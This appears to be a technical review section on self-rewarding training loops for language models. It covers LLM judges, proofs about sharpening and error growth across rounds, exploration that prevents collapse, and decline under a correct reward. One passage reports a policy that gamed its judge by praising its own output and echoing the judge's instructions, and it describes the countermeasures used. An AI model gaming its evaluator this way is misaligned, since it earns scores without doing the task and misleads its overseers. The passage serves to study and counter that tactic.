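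A judge with a trusted reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad responses) was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference nor other supporting information. But on summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. Having the judge solve the problem first has the same limitation. Two good explanations of why we see one side of the Moon can differ, so a judge that writes its own still has to decide whether the other is right.

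### Responses that praise themselves

A policy can also raise its score by adding text that doesn't help with the task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict what a computer system will return after an AI agent acts on it, such as the output of a command. During reinforcement learning, a judge rated each prediction on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. The policy learned to praise its own output and repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more faithful.

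Zuo and colleagues took three countermeasures. For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave it either full marks or none, and they combined this result with the judge's score in a ratio of one to nine. They also told the judge to assess predictable content by exact match, so that praise in that content earned nothing. They extracted the prediction from the policy's output and gave the judge only that, which excluded any comments in the policy's reasoning.

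Extraction and exact matching help against self-praise because developers can identify the text that should not count. They would have done little against the mistakes in Zhou's experiment, because those were in the solutions themselves and the judge could not recognise them without working out the answer.

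## Proofs about self-rewarding loops: when errors fade and when they grow

In experiments, some self-judging loops improved for several rounds, while others using the same method got worse. Several groups have tried to prove when each outcome should occur, using loops simple enough to analyse mathematically.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. In the loop they analyse, however, the reward for a response is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to it. The theorem therefore shows that the model becomes confident in the response it considers most probable, whether or not that response is correct.

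### Sharpening

Training a model on its own outputs cannot add information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains from such training as sharpening, in which a model that can already recognise good responses learns to produce them more often.

Their proofs use the simplest possible self-reward, $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. If the policy trains on this reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

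$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy's probabilities are the squares of these, rescaled to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first response gets a probability above 0.99. The formula contains no measure of quality, so if the first response is the mistaken account of the Moon, the policy will almost always give it.

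Sharpening improves a model only if its most probable response tends to be a good one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and found some support for it. On six tasks with seven models, drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable whole response because a likely first token may lead only to unlikely continuations. It always finds that response if the response has more than half of the total probability.

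Sharpening also requires the model to generate its top-scoring response often enough for training to find it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is that response.

### One update and many

Fu and colleagues extend this analysis to several rounds. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two responses to each of $n$ prompts and uses its own log-probabilities as the rewards. A DPO-style update, with $\pi_t$ as the reference, then fits the difference between the two implicit rewards to the difference between the two log-probabilities. The new model supplies the rewards for the next round.

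They measure how spread out a model is by its condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's favourite response to prompt $x$. If the favourite always has a probability of 0.5, $\kappa_t$ is 2. Long responses give far larger values. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000.

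The first theorem concerns a single update. An update fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite a probability of at most one half. For the hardest problems, whatever the algorithm,

$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x) \mid x) \le \tfrac12\right] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of models that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ is its size, and $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. If $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, one update can fail on a substantial share of prompts. The theorem shows only that such hard problems exist, so a particular model may do much better.

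The theorem for $T$ rounds needs four assumptions:

- **Realisability:** the ideal result of each update belongs to $\Pi$.
- **Minimum confidence:** for every prompt and in every round from 0 to $T$, the favourite has a probability of at least $c > 0$.
- **Margin:** the favourite's log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma > 0$.
- **Weak penalty:** $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. (The main text once prints the weight of the KL penalty as $1/\beta$, but the loss and the proof use $\beta$.)

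Let $q_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Under these assumptions, with high probability over the samples drawn,

$$q_T \lesssim \frac{L + F_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}, \qquad F_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{\,T-1}}}$$

In the bound, the fading term $F_T$ captures the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The lasting term $L$ remains no matter how many rounds follow, but it scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of samples per round halves it.

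The table uses the example values $\kappa_0 = 50$, $c = 0.01$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, and ignores the constants and logarithms that the theorem leaves out.

| Samples per round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 40,000 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 samples, no number of further rounds brings the bound below 0.40.

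The definition of $c$ also weakens the claim that repetition overcomes a poor start. Because $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including round 0, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term is therefore never larger than the lasting one, even after a single round, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model has very low confidence, $c$ is small and the lasting term stays large. Measuring $c$ only from round 1 onwards would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that an unsure model becomes confident, which is part of what it is meant to prove.

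For long responses, the bound requires impractical amounts of data. With $c$ at 1 in 38,000, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, it stays above 1, and so is uninformative, until each round has about 15 million samples. Fu and colleagues also prove a version for linear softmax models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. They leave the extension to transformers, which current language models use, as an open problem.

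### Confidence without correctness

The effect of the reward is easiest to see when every update reaches its exact optimum. Each round then raises the previous model's probabilities to the power $1 + 1/\beta$, and for any two responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y' \mid x)} = \left(1 + \frac1\beta\right)^{T} \log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y' \mid x)}$$

The factor in front is positive, so the order of the responses never changes. If the starting model ranks the mistaken Moon response above the correct one, every later model does too, by a growing margin. Sampling error or shared parameters could reverse the order in practice, but the reward does not make a reversal towards the truth more likely.

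A guarantee about accuracy also needs the share $a$ of prompts on which the model's favourite response is right. If the trained model gives that same favourite a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts, its accuracy is within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of $a$. Sharpening therefore moves accuracy towards $a$, which can raise or lower it. Suppose the right response is the favourite on 70% of prompts, where it has a probability of 60%, and has a probability of 20% on the rest. Sharpening then raises accuracy from 48% to 70%. If the right response is the favourite on only 40% of prompts, again with a probability of 60%, and has a probability of 45% on the rest, accuracy falls from 51% to 40%.

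Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. They describe a later stage of efficient statistical learning, but the reward in that stage is still the model's own log-probability. CREAM's convergence theorem has a similar gap, since it covers the training loss but not whether the labels are correct.

They also present the results of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment as consistent with an exponential fade, in which early gains are large and later ones small. But the win rate in that experiment rose almost as much in the second self-judged round as in the first, which fits that pattern poorly. The judge also gave written scores, which can rank a less probable response above a more probable one. CREAM's first self-labelled round matches the theory more closely, because its code ranks responses by their probability under the initial model.

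Another weakness of log-probability as a reward is that it favours short responses, because each extra token can only lower a response's total probability. When He and colleagues used the response's probability as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its answers became too brief. Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens led to repetitive text instead. This length bias does not arise in the proofs because they assume that all responses have the same length.

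A model can recover from its own errors when valid examples keep arriving from outside. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator that must learn to produce new, valid strings from a stream of examples. An adversary may mix the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones, into the stream. The paper proves that, for any countable collection of possible languages, a generator can still eventually produce only valid new strings if the stream sooner or later contains every valid string. For some uncountable collections, the replayed outputs make this impossible. The setting has no rewards or preferences, and the positive result depends on outside information that Fu and colleagues' loop never receives.

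### Majority votes and exploration

He and colleagues' theorem on majority voting also describes sharpening, but of final answers rather than whole responses. If the leading answer has probability $p$, an exact update raises it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that its probability rises at every step. These assumptions do not ensure convergence to 100%, because a probability can keep rising and still level off at, for example, 60%. The stated geometric rate holds only if the updates come close enough to the optimum.

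The theorem also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model shares its parameters between problems. He and colleagues took six problems where the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and trained a model on them one at a time. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

Developers can try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, meaning any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong it must be for one problem with $n$ possible answers. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the chance that another attempt agrees with it, and exploration of strength $w$ pulls the policy towards giving all answers equal probability. There are three regimes, with boundaries at $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$. For ten answers:

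| Strength of exploration | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer dominates, almost always the one that led at the start |
| Between 0.10 and 0.28 | One answer dominates or all are equally probable, depending on the start |
| Above 0.28 | All ten answers are equally probable |

The boundaries follow from the points at which the two forces balance. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the forces balance when

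$$w = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The product $M(1-M)$ is at most one quarter, which gives the upper boundary. With ten answers and $w = 0.2$, the balance points are at about 24% and 76%. A leading answer that starts above 24% moves to 76%, while one that starts lower falls back to 10%. Preventing collapse is therefore easiest early in training. The numbers also depend on the reward. For majority voting with ten answers and groups of 16 attempts, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77.

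Another form of exploration gives a bonus to rare answers. Near collapse, a typical group of $G$ attempts contains $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The majority vote gives each copy 1 point more than the different answer. A bonus of $b$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share gives the different answer an advantage of $b\log(G-1)$, so it gains probability only if

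$$b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, this threshold is 0.51. GRPO's division by the standard deviation triples the majority's lead here, so a bonus added after the division must be about three times as large, or 1.55, to undo a collapse.

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 128 problems, chosen so that the leading answer was initially wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. Applying a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to at most 2%, while applying the same bonus after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

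The bonus kept more right answers available but made single attempts less accurate. At least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0% of the problems with the bonus and 56.1% without it. Single attempts were right 36.5% of the time with the bonus, 48.1% without it and 35.4% before training. Half of the leading answers were right, so full sharpening would give 50%, which is close to the 48.1% reached without the bonus. When a separate reward model chose among 32 attempts, it picked a right answer on 56.9% of the problems with the bonus, 52.6% without it and 60.3% before training.

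Exploration of this kind treats all answers alike, so for a single problem it cannot change which answer is most likely. It affects whether the policy settles on that answer and how firmly. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes between answers, such as a verifier.

The analysis covers agreement and majority voting, not written self-judgement. A judge that scores responses in words may rank a rare response above a common one, which could correct an error if the common response is wrong or introduce one if it is right. Neither this analysis nor Fu and colleagues' theorems show which outcome is more likely.

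### A toy model of errors across rounds

A simple recursion illustrates the difference between fading and growing errors. Let $e_t$ be the share of wrong labels in round $t$, and suppose

$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + 0.02$$

The factor $g$ determines how much of one round's error carries over to the next, and each round adds 0.02 of new error. The numbers are invented, and none of the experiments measured $g$.

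| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.085 | Settles at 0.04 |
| $g = 1.2$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 | Would pass 1 in round 5 |

When $g$ is below 1, the error settles at $0.02/(1-g)$ whatever its starting value. When $g$ is above 1, the error grows until the recursion is no longer valid, because the fraction of wrong labels cannot exceed 1. Fu and colleagues' proof uses a recursion with $g$ below 1, but applies it to the condition number $\kappa_t$, which measures lack of confidence rather than error.

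Wolf and colleagues' loop, which retrained its reward model on correct labels, resembles the case with $g$ below 1. So does Zhu and colleagues' self-judging loop with Llama 3.1 8B, in which the judge became more accurate. Llama 2's decline in the CREAM experiments resembles the case with $g$ above 1, as does the decline of Llama 3.1 8B after Zhu and colleagues corrupted its first labels. With a frozen judge, $g$ is close to 1, because the judge's errors mostly persist without growing.

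A constant $g$ is probably too simple. Llama 3.1 8B improved when its first labels were mostly right and declined when enough of them were wrong, so $g$ may rise with the error. Such a loop would have a tipping point, below which errors fade and above which they grow. Majority-vote training on hard problems also improved for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

### Collapse under a correct reward

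Training can also fail when the reward contains no judging error. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded attempts more likely. A program ran each solution and gave it a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it did not.

In one 200-step run, the share of problems the larger model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. The training score itself fell, unlike in ordinary overoptimisation, so the policy cannot have been exploiting a faulty judge.

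Lin then trained the larger model in three stretches of 50 steps, each starting where the previous one ended. The success rate reached at least 94% at some point in every stretch. The table shows the rate at the end of each stretch.

| KL penalty | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 75 | 22 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The penalty did not prevent the decline. Lin argues that it kept the model close to its reference, which was the damaged version from the end of the previous stretch. Fu and Xue gave a similar explanation for the harm from wrong labels in their DPO loop. Lin's argument cannot explain the decline in the first stretch, when the reference was still undamaged.

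The size of the collapse varies between runs. When Lin repeated the three stretches without a penalty on five random seeds, the final success rate averaged 22.5%, slightly below the 25% at which the run above started. Chains of ten shorter stretches ended at 11.8% on average with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. Both algorithms lost about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of a typical stretch, but GRPO finished higher because it carried more of its progress into the next stretch.

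Lin attributes the decline to the policy losing variety as it narrows to a few brittle patterns. The main experiments tracked only the success rate, so they did not test this explanation. It is consistent with *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models. The guide describes runs that stay stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly collapse, because the learning rate stays at its peak while output variety falls. It recommends lowering the learning rate during training and stopping when variety becomes too low.

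Training with a correct reward can avoid collapse. In the programming experiments of *Beyond Binary* (2026), two methods that rewarded solutions based on test results kept improving, while one with a fixed reward model collapsed after about 190 steps. Lin's models were also small and several generations old.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu conclude from Lin's result that optimisation dynamics alone can make a self-trained model worse. Developers can look for signs of whether the judge or the optimisation is at fault by tracking the training score alongside an external measure. If the score rises while the external measure falls, the judge is the likely cause. If both fall, the learning rate, sampling or update rule may be the cause, and a better judge would not necessarily help.
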